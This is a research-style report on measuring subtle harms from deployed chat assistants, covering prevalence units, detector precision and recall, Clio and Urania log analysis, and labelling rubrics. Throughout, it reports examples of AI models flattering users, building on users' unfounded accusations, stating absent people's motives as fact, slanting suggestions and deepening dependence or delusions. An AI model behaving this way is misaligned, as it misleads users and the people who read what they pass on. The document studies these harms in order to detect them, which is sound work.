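# Measuring Subtle Harms from Deployed Language Models at Scale

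## What low-visibility harms are and why ordinary safety checks miss them

Companies that deploy large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, check the output for harm. Most of these checks target overt harm, such as threats, slurs or instructions for making a weapon, which almost any reader can recognise. A low-visibility harm is hard to recognise in a single output and shows mainly through repetition, accumulation or comparison. For example, an answer may be slightly wrong, lean to one side or go along with a mistaken belief, and even a careful reader may let it pass.

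Harms that are hard to see can still be severe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a dangerous answer leaves text that an investigator can copy and inspect. A gradual shift in someone's confidence or willingness to consider other views leaves no evidence as clear. The cause is also hard to identify. If a user becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant every day, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both.

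### Three forms

Small falsehoods are the simplest case. Suppose someone asks how to contest a parking fine, and the answer is clear and correct except that it gives the deadline as 28 days when the local rule is 21. A reviewer who does not know the local rule will see nothing wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which put several models through three rounds of evaluation, reports that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

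Framing, meaning the selection, emphasis and wording of information, can mislead without a single false statement. For example, a resident asks for a summary of a plan for a bus lane, and the model writes three paragraphs about shopkeepers who expect to lose trade and half a sentence about passengers who would save time. Undue agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, belongs in the same category. The resident might add that the council must be taking bribes, and the model might build on the accusation without asking what supports it. Misleading framing deserves at least as much concern as outright falsehood. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which falsehoods were no more persuasive than selectively presented facts.

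The remaining form is persuasive content that users pass on. For example, a parent asks for help with a letter to the local paper about a school merger. The draft sounds more certain and forceful than the parent is, but the parent signs it anyway, and several thousand people who had no part in the chat read it. The parent's approval does little to prevent this. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political opinion paragraphs with and without AI assistance and asked separate readers to judge the results blind. With assistance, the writers seemed more opinionated and competent, among other things. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the assisted text.

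Nobody meant any harm in the three examples. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates deliberate misuse from unintended harm, and divides unintended harm by whether it falls on the user or on someone else. The wrong deadline hurts the user. A check that examines only what happens to users will miss the letter's effect on other people.

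### Why the usual checks fail

Content filters check messages for categories of forbidden material, such as violence, hate or sexual content. The wrong deadline and the lopsided summary fall into none of these categories. The best available evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examined how many published chatbot failures existing moderation systems would have prevented. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents, mostly from the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), social media and the news, and kept the 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. They also made a harmless version of each conversation by rewriting the chatbot's replies. Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the incidents, the largest category by far.

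They then ran ten moderation systems over both sets. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 of the 68 harmful conversations, Perspective (a widely used toxicity scorer) caught 7, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 33. Le Jeune and colleagues give three explanations. Most systems cannot detect a problem that arises across messages rather than within one. They miss factual errors when they have no reliable source to compare against. Their generic categories also do not match an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on promising refunds.

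These numbers come from only sixty-eight cases, and Le Jeune and colleagues themselves warn against treating the set as a quantitative benchmark. They also selected for harm to the company that ran the chatbot, mostly damage to its reputation, which is not the same as harm to users. The more important limitation is that the set includes only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. Low-visibility harms are largely the ones nobody published, so a filter's score on this set probably overestimates how well it would do on them.

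Single-prompt tests can also miss harms that develop over a long interaction. In the usual safety test, which Ibrahim and colleagues call static, a researcher sends the model a fixed prompt and scores the response in isolation. They describe a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard evaluation, yet over time the replies could shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence. This is partly because small effects compound and partly because some behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which models began to express human-like desires only a few turns into a conversation. Static tests also don't account for differences between users, although models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

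Their last criticism applies even to longer test conversations. A static test can show that a response contains manipulative language but not that the language changed anyone's decision, and for harms of this kind the effect on the person is the harm. Li and colleagues add that a test with many turns is no better if the evaluator labels only the final answer. Single-response tests can still be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that once experiments with people have linked a pattern of wording to an effect, researchers can go back to looking for that pattern in cheap static tests. For most of the patterns in question, nobody has run those experiments.

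Users could in principle report what safety checks miss, but few report anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns; they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. More feedback would not solve the problem, because people cannot report what they do not notice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about public issues while an assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the slant or its influence.

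Users sometimes give positive feedback on conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations flagged for a potential to disempower the user received thumbs up more often than the baseline. Users who suspect an error may also not act on it. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described passing on a model's output with minimal checking when they faced a deadline or when the stakes seemed low. People who later read that output have no feedback button for reporting errors.

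### Small rates, large volumes

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a harm of this kind, on a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. That is 10,000 harmful conversations a day, or 3.65 million a year. A safety team that reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 90% chance of finding none of them, and could easily conclude that the problem does not exist. If cases occur at random, someone who has ten conversations a day has about a 31% chance of encountering at least one within a year.

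Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that many small errors add up to something worse than their sum. They call the problem "careless speech", meaning text that answers a factual question, that an ordinary user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of several defects. These include factual errors, reliance on a single school of thought, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, and references that do not support the claim. The definition therefore covers small falsehoods and much of framing.

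Wachter and colleagues describe an immediate harm, in which one person is misinformed, and a cumulative harm to shared knowledge. Models favour statements that occur often in their training data, so they repeat majority accounts, and minority accounts fade. People publish the output and developers train later models on it, which narrows the range of accounts further. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is, so it is best read as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by measurement. The article illustrates careless speech with individual mistakes by 2023 systems, such as a wrong birthplace and an invented indictment of Boris Johnson, and Wachter and colleagues say that a full accounting of the communal harms is not yet possible.

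A serious objection to this way of thinking is that a small influence is not necessarily a harm. Good advice is supposed to change what people believe. Li and colleagues, who want more attention to accumulating risks, concede that persuasion alone is not manipulation and that users can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. Assistants can also make people more accurate. In a small human study within *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark on Chinese misinformation, participants with elementary schooling judged 58.3% of the pre-2023 items correctly on their own and 79.3% with a model's help; for master's students the figures were 73.0% and 85.0%. The study divided 48 participants among four educational levels and four conditions, so each figure comes from only about three people. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising.

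The objection holds against measurements that count every changed mind as harm, but not when researchers choose an adverse outcome in advance, such as a false belief or a worse decision, and compare it with what would have happened without the assistant. Average gains in accuracy don't rule out harm either. People working on their own err in different directions, so many of their mistakes cancel out, but people who consult the same model may share its mistakes. A population could then become more accurate on average and more uniformly wrong on particular points.

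### The terms of measurement

Prevalence is the share of a stated population in which the harm occurs. The population has to be specified because "one in 10,000" could refer to claims, responses, conversations or users, and each would be a different finding about the same service.

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so counting harms requires a detector, which is any automated procedure that labels an output as showing the harm or not. A detector can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or an LLM judge, a language model that applies written criteria to other models' output. The judge in *Safety Nudges* (2026) is typical. It receives a list of harm categories, instructions for applying them and a transcript, and returns a category with a short rationale and the supporting passages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds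 with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and the judge checks only what the classifier flags.

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The RealHarm counts show how the three measures differ.

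| Detector | Harmful flagged (of 68) | Harmless flagged (of 68) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 | 11.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 | 48.5% | 1.5% | 97.1% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 | 76.5% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judge | 60 | 3 | 88.2% | 4.4% | 95.2% |

The last two are easy to confuse. Le Jeune and colleagues report a false positive rate of 40.2% for LLM Guard, an open-source filter, but that figure is the 35 false alarms divided by all 87 flags, which is one minus precision. The actual false positive rate is 35 divided by the 68 harmless conversations, or 51.5%.

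The confusion matters because precision depends on how common the harm is, and half of the RealHarm conversations are harmful. Suppose the Claude judge had the same recall and false positive rate on the service with 100 million conversations a day, 10,000 of them harmful. It would flag about 8,800 harmful conversations and 4.4 million harmless ones (4.4%). Precision would fall from 95% to about 0.2%, or one real case in every 500 flags. The false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only three errors. Ordinary traffic is also probably easier to judge, since the harmless twins keep the provocative questions from the original incidents. Even so, a rate a hundred times lower would still produce five false alarms for every real case flagged.

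Subtle harms are also harder to label. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models identified explicit harm best and implicit harm worst when given one sentence at a time. In long inputs, recall and precision dropped as the share of harmful content shrank.

Measuring a harm requires four quantities, and a good detector supplies only the first, which is how often the harm occurs. The second is how far an exposure moves a belief or a decision, which requires evidence about people. The third is how many people are affected. 10,000 cases a day could be 10,000 people exposed once each or 1,000 people exposed ten times each, which may be much worse if the harm accumulates. The fourth is how far the content spreads. A single letter to the editor drafted in a chat can reach more readers than there were harmful conversations that day, and they all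 read it after the chat log ends.

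## Deciding what to count and which conversations to use

Before building a detector, researchers have to decide what to count, what qualifies as harm, what to compare the result with and which conversations to search. These choices alone can change the result substantially.

### The unit

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant for a month. They have 10,000 conversations, which contain 40,000 responses and 400,000 factual claims. Reviewers find 800 false claims, spread over 600 responses, 400 conversations and 200 users. The prevalence of falsehood is then 0.2% of claims, 1.5% of responses, 4% of conversations or 20% of users. All four figures are correct, so a company could publish whichever one suits it.

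The same thing happens with real data. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors for users' hostility towards the model over 777,453 English conversations. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages but 6.82% of conversations, since one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one, most often a jailbreak (a prompt meant to override a model's rules), so counting distinct texts would have given a third rate.

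The right unit to count depends on the harm. A wrong deadline is a single claim, but a lopsided summary may contain no false claims, so a reviewer has to judge the whole response. To see that a model went along with a user's mistaken belief, the reviewer also needs the user's messages. Growing dependence shows only in a single user's history.

A badly chosen unit of counting can hide a change for the worse. If a model's answers contain ten claims each and every claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of answers contain an error. If the next version gets only 1.5% of claims wrong but writes twenty claims per answer, the error rate per claim falls, but the share of answers containing an error rises to about 26%.

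Histories are the hardest unit to study. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) uses a random sample of about 4.46 million conversations from 13 days of traffic. In each category of emotional conversation, the sample held at most 1.15 conversations per user. Anthropic gives this figure to show that heavy users don't drive the results, but it also means that the sample contains almost no information about what happens to one person over months.

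The sampling method also affects how common a harm appears. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used two methods in *Clio*, their paper on Anthropic's system for analysing its users' conversations in bulk. Drawing conversations at random gives each one equal weight. Drawing responses at random and then taking the conversation around each gives more weight to long conversations, so one with twenty responses is roughly twenty times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single response. A harm that tends to develop late in long conversations will therefore look more common under the second method.

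### Harm potential, actualised harm and behaviour

The person with the parking fine reads that the deadline is 28 days when it is 21. The conversation has harm potential, meaning features that could lead to harm, whether or not harm followed. A reviewer who knows the local rule can see this from the text. Actualised harm requires evidence that something happened, for example that the person appealed on day 25 and lost. The log will contain that evidence only if the person comes back and mentions it, and most people have no reason to. A count of actualised harm from chat logs is therefore a lower bound, possibly a very low one. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the fundamental limits of their system, which covers conversations but not what people do afterwards.

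Potential for harm is easier to count than actual harm, but readers can confuse the two. If one conversation in 1,000 has the potential for harm and 2% of those lead to a bad outcome, the rate of actual harm is one in 50,000. The 2% has to come from another source, such as a follow-up survey or an experiment.

Researchers can also measure an observable behaviour that might raise or lower the risk. In its 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude answer yes-or-no questions about each conversation, including whether the assistant directed the user to a professional or an authoritative source, and whether it pushed back on something the user said or requested. People can label such behaviour fairly consistently. In a check on 100 conversations, human raters agreed with Claude's pushback labels 89.8% of the time.

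The drawback is that a behaviour may be only loosely related to the harm. Anthropic's pushback question, for example, also counts refusals, so a model that refused reasonable requests and went along with every mistaken belief could score well on it. For most work on logs, harm potential is the better target, provided that whoever publishes the rate calls it potential harm.

### The comparison

A prevalence figure means little without something to compare it with. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. One said that after running a published test "you end up with a number" and must then decide "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that test designers publish the scores their tests give on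 known datasets, so that users can compare their own scores against them.

Comparing a model with an earlier one shows whether an update made things worse, but not whether people would be better off without the assistant. That requires a comparison with whatever they would have used instead, such as a search engine, Wikipedia or a human adviser. A solicitor would probably get the parking deadline right more often than a chatbot, but hardly anyone hires a solicitor over a parking fine. A search might lead to the council's own page, which is accurate, but some people will misread it. Comparing the page with the chatbot's answer would therefore make the search engine look better than it is, and a fair test would compare what people believe after using each.

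Few studies of real usage include this kind of comparison. The nearest example comes from a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a group at Oxford found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment go together in these conversations much as they do in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These results are early, and they compare how the states relate to one another, so one activity could frustrate people far more than the other and still show the same pattern.

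Comparing the logs of two models can also mislead, because different models attract different users. Among the 24 models with enough conversations to compare, Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with harassing user messages ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of this difference came from who used each model, not from models provoking people. The harassment rate in first messages, which users write before the model has responded, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while the rate in messages that followed a response ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves has to send both models the same prompts or assign users to them at random.

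### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it names. In the 2025 study, Anthropic measured how users' mood changed by comparing the sentiment of their first three messages with that of their last three. It instructed the model to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion on display, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a message to rate as positive. This is a reasonable way to measure expressed tone, which is what Anthropic says it measured. Using the result as evidence about users' wellbeing would create a validity problem, however accurately the model followed its instructions.

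Two detectors with the same label can also measure different things. Zeng and colleagues used a list of hostile phrases and the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's moderation service. The phrase list flagged 31,755 user messages and the moderation categories flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages appeared in both sets, about 7% of all flagged messages. The phrase list picked up jailbreaks, which often contain nothing toxic. The moderation service picked up messages that are toxic but not aimed at the model, such as requests for racist jokes. In a sample of 223 messages that only the moderation categories flagged, an LLM judge classified 8.1% as directed at the assistant.

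Even when both detectors flagged a message, it was really directed at the assistant only 35% of the time. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues cut their estimate from 3.0% of user messages to 0.9%. The lower estimate still leaves out cases that both detectors missed, and 4 of the 29 unflagged messages checked were cases.

Harvey and colleagues borrow an approach from the social sciences, where researchers write down a definition of what they want to measure before they build an instrument, apply it and question the results. Designers of tests for language models often skip the definition, which makes it impossible to ask how well the test works. Researchers defining sycophancy, for example, need to be more specific than "agreeing too much with the user". They have to decide whether agreement counts when the user is right, and whether praise for a mediocre poem counts when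 no fact is at stake.

The practitioners interviewed worked on representational harms, meaning output that demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light or leaves it out. All of them had rejected at least one published instrument. According to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the interviews, 11 of the 12 raised concerns about validity, and 11 complained that instruments were not specific enough to their own system. One had examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Some found mislabelled examples in every benchmark they opened. Others needed tests for a workplace tool but could find only tests for general chat. Half distrusted public benchmarks altogether, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

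None of the participants had rejected an instrument because it gave unstable results. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments failed on other grounds before anyone checked their stability. The interviews can't show how common any of these complaints are, because the team sent cold emails to 73 people and got one interview, and those who agreed to talk were probably the ones with complaints. Participants said they had met similar problems with other contested concepts, including disinformation, so the complaints probably also apply to low-visibility harms.

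### Sources of conversations

No source of conversations covers everyone, and each supports different conclusions.

| Source | Who is missing | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Other companies' users, and often business customers | How often something happens on that service | Effects outside the chat |
| Public collections | Most ordinary users, and all users of newer models | Whether a detector works, since anyone can read the text | Rates in ordinary use today |
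| Donated logs | People who decline, and chats that donors remove | One person's use over time, alongside survey answers | Rates among all users |
| Feedback submissions | Nearly everyone, above all users who noticed nothing | What users like and object to | The prevalence of any harm |
| Scripted outside audits | Real users | Differences between models or between prompts | How often real users meet the problem |

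Provider logs reflect ordinary use more closely than other sources, but they have large gaps. The published results from Clio cover Free and Pro accounts but not corporate or developer accounts, so they leave out people who use Claude through an employer's account or another company's product. Even a precise rate for one assistant may not hold for another with different users.

Researchers without access to a provider's data mostly use two public collections. WildChat holds about a million conversations from people who accepted free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a public website. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million, collected from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Tamkin and colleagues analysed both and found that neither resembled Claude's traffic. A large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for an image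 generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were testing what the models would do, and one large group of conversations consisted of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as rates for deployed assistants in general. Error counts from these collections also measure old models that providers have since replaced.

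Public collections are still the best place to test a method, because anyone can read the conversations and check the labels. Before its 2025 study, Anthropic ran two pilots on WildChat and found so many requests for advertisements, reports and stories that it excluded content creation from the final sample. It also merged psychotherapy and counselling, because they overlapped heavily in their themes and in the labels the model assigned.

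Feedback submissions are too sparse to estimate a rate, but they are convenient for checking a detector by hand because users who submit feedback usually agree to let staff read the conversation. The 100 conversations behind the 89.8% agreement figure came from users who had sent feedback, reported bugs or otherwise opted in. Agreement could be higher or lower on other users' conversations.

When volunteers donate their full chat histories, researchers can follow one person across months and several assistants and ask what they did with the advice, which most provider samples don't allow. But people with something embarrassing in their history are less likely to donate it, and they may be the people for whom the assistant matters most. Donated logs can therefore show that a pattern of dependence exists and what it looks like, though the pattern may be much more or less common among donors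 than among users in general.

In an outside audit, the researcher writes the prompts. An auditor can ask five assistants the same question about a bus lane a hundred times each, or run a paired test, in which two prompts differ in one feature, such as the user's political side. This allows a controlled comparison without anyone's permission. It doesn't show how often real people ask these questions, and a model may behave differently through a developer interface than in the consumer app.

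Audits and logs can each provide some of the information the other lacks. If an audit finds that 2% of answers about legal deadlines are wrong, and a provider's logs show that 1% of answers concern legal deadlines, roughly 0.02% of all answers contain this error. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the audit's scripted questions match the ones users ask.

### How Clio analyses private logs

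Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is meant to let a provider learn from its logs without people reading them. Tamkin and colleagues describe its procedure as follows.

1. **Extracting features.** A small model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code handles simple features, such as the number of turns.
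2. **Embedding.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. There can be thousands of groups.
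4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description. It then arranges the groups under broader headings.
5. **Checking privacy.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes those that contain private information.

The procedure costs an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, as did 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model did this check too, and was right on 98% of 1,237 test cases, which included invented private details.

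Extraction is the most important step for low-visibility harms. The model might summarise the parking conversation as "the user asked how to contest a parking fine", which omits the wrong deadline before clustering starts, and the conversation might then end up in a group about appealing penalties. Clio can reveal such an error only if the model doing the extraction is asked about errors and can recognise one.

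The published validation doesn't settle whether it can. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, where random guessing would get 5% right. On a similar set about unethical or dangerous topics, accuracy was 84%. They also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the failures were long conversations whose summaries left out some of the user's requests. These are good results for sorting conversations by subject, but Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the original paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures for them.

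The same appendix warns strongly against using Clio's groups to estimate how common a harm is. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour naming harmful behaviour, so a group's title can describe agreeing with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories that include a "nothing notable" option, and using the open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

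Grouping conversations can also hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 cases. If the minimum group size were 50, those cases could not form their own group and would be placed in a larger one whose title describes something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

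### Privacy guarantees

Clio protects privacy with several imperfect safeguards applied in sequence, and offers no mathematical guarantee. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks with the published results of the 2026 pilot, and the team could not identify any user. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that layered safeguards like these can leak private information, and argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an adversary.

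Some researchers therefore prefer differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what a system publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built an alternative to Clio on this principle. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and let *M* be the procedure that turns a set into published summaries. For every set of possible outputs *E*, the guarantee requires

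$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

When ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not the set includes a given person's conversation, so it reveals very little about that conversation. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it computes the centres of the groups, their sizes and their most common keywords. A model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and another model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions, which is Urania's main advantage over Clio.

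This approach loses detail. A list of some 200 keywords can show that people discuss parking fines, but it is unlikely to show that answers about a bus lane leave out the passengers' point of view. Counts remain more useful. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image generation, describes combining Urania with multiple-choice questions about each conversation and adding noise to the totals. With ε at 0.1, the usual method would shift a count by about 10 on average, which is negligible for a count of 20,000 but large for a count of 25.

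Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person, so it weakens in proportion to the number of conversations a person contributes. Someone with fifty conversations in the data has much less protection than someone with one. A study of accumulating harm needs these long histories, which are the hardest to protect.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

One objection to results from private logs is that nobody outside the company can verify them. The company chooses the sample, runs the models and decides what to publish, and a reader who doubts a label can't look at the conversation.

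The 2026 pilot gave a partial answer. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, and Anthropic ran each set on about 250,000 conversations. The teams were free to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic released the totals and descriptions it had given them. It had already removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around its safeguards. Outsiders can now reanalyse these results, which is an improvement on a company report, but they still can't tell whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

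Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. Its own researchers reword their questions over several weeks to reduce this problem. The outside groups couldn't do so because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. Testing on public data can therefore catch some bad questions, but it doesn't show that the rest will work on private conversations. To check that, someone independent of the provider would need permission to read a random sample of the private conversations and compare them with the labels.

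## Building a detector and checking it against human judgement

A detector's labels are useful only if people applying the same written rule to the same conversations mostly reach the same answers. Researchers therefore write the rule first. They then collect examples, have people label a sample, choose a detector, set its threshold on one group of labelled cases and test it on another.

### Writing the specification

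A specification defines the behaviour, the text the labeller may read, and the exceptions. Suppose a team wants to find answers that state a third person's motives as fact. An assistant has only one side of a quarrel, so it cannot know why the other person acted, but a user may end a friendship over its guess. A short rubric could look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | Answer "yes" if the response presents a motive of a real, absent person as established when nothing in the conversation establishes it. Read the response and the user's earlier messages. |
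| Exceptions | Fiction and role-play; motives the person has stated; repeating the user's view as the user's view |
| Positive case | "Your manager left you off the email because she feels threatened by you." |
| Negative case | "She may have forgotten, or she may want a smaller meeting. You could ask her." |
| Borderline case | "It sounds as though she wants you out." Answer "yes" if the rest of the response relies on this guess, and "no" if it treats the guess as one possibility. |

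The borderline case establishes that a hedged accusation still counts, which two sensible labellers would otherwise disagree about. Without it, accusations that begin with "it sounds as though" could all go unflagged.

Teams rarely get the labelling rules right the first time. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They started with 53 behaviours to label and kept 28. For each one, they wrote up to 12 positive and negative examples and explained why each did or did not fit. In three rounds, they labelled messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and rewrote the rules where the two disagreed. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the rules, but it also tailors them to the messages used, so the final check needs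 new messages.

A loose definition can change what a number means. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) labelled 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion app, that users posted on Reddit. Their instructions to the models define harmful sexual behaviour as unwanted remarks by the chatbot, but also include conversations that the user enjoys. About 48% of the conversations were labelled as harmful sexual behaviour, but that figure doesn't show how many users objected.

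### Examples and human labels

A random sample contains few cases of a rare harm, so teams use a cheap model to search for positive examples, or they generate them. The negative examples should resemble the harm but fall outside the rule. A classifier trained on unfounded accusations and cake recipes, for example, would learn to detect quarrels in general, including those where the accusations are justified.

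Annotators should not see the detector's output, and Moore and colleagues hid it from theirs. For AICompanionBench, one annotator labelled every conversation and then revised the labels using the predictions of 20 models as a reference. Ren and colleagues scored the same 20 models against the revised labels, which probably inflated the models' scores.

The sample should include cases the detector did not flag, because flagged cases are enough to estimate precision but cannot show what the detector missed. For each behaviour, Moore and colleagues drew ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random, 560 in all. The model matched the human majority on 77.9% of them, but this figure does not measure accuracy on ordinary messages because flagged messages make up half of the sample.

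Raw agreement also looks better than it is when a harm is rare, since two people who answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, or Fleiss's kappa for more than two labellers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person answers "yes". If two labellers each flag 5% of messages, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. For the same reason, the 89.8% agreement on Anthropic's pushback labels would be more impressive if half of those conversations contained pushback than if a tenth did.

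People often disagree about subtle behaviour. In Moore and colleagues' check, kappa was 0.613 among the human labellers and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports similar human agreement on whether a message endorses a delusion, at 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages. The model's precision on chatbot messages was 75% and its recall 82%, measured against the majority of three people. Some of its apparent errors must be cases where the three people disagreed.

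Careless labelling and real ambiguity both lower kappa, but they need different remedies. A careless labeller will contradict their own earlier answers when given the same items again. Disagreement caused by ambiguity persists after a second careful reading and concentrates on the same items. More training will not remove it, and forcing everyone to pick one answer hides it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting labellers mark every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller labels. For a subtle harm, a team can record "either answer is reasonable" and publish the rate with and without those cases.

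### Choosing a detector and a threshold

The cheapest detector is a linear classifier. It takes the embedding of a response, *x*, and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The result is a score between 0 and 1. Such a classifier can screen millions of responses cheaply, but it may fail on wording that was missing from its training examples.

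An LLM judge needs no training examples because it reads the rubric directly, but it costs far more per response. Guard models, which are language models trained specifically for moderation, lie in between. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compares several of them with general LLM judges. Some guard models, such as Qwen3Guard, apply a fixed list of categories. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy with each case, so a team could give them the rubric on motives without retraining them.

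Most of these detectors can produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. A low threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Moore and colleagues had their model score each message from 0 to 10 and used a cutoff of 7 for most behaviours, raising it to 9 for messages about self-harm and violence to favour precision. Even so, when two of the team read every message flagged for violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations of the same kind, sets a separate cutoff for each behaviour.

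The team should choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and report the results on another. If they try twenty thresholds on the same cases, the best one will score highest partly by chance, so its score on those cases will be too high. The test set also needs enough positive cases. If a detector finds 16 of 20, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

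In a cascade, the screening threshold should be low, because cases the screen drops never reach the judge. If the screen passes 90% of harmful cases and the judge confirms 85% of those, the cascade finds 76.5% of all harmful cases. The cascade also reduces false positives. If the screen passes 3% of harmless cases and the judge wrongly confirms 5% of those, the false positive rate is 0.15%. On the service with 100 million conversations a day and 10,000 harmful ones, precision would then be about 5%, far better than the 0.2% calculated earlier for a judge alone, but about 19 of every 20 flags would still be wrong.

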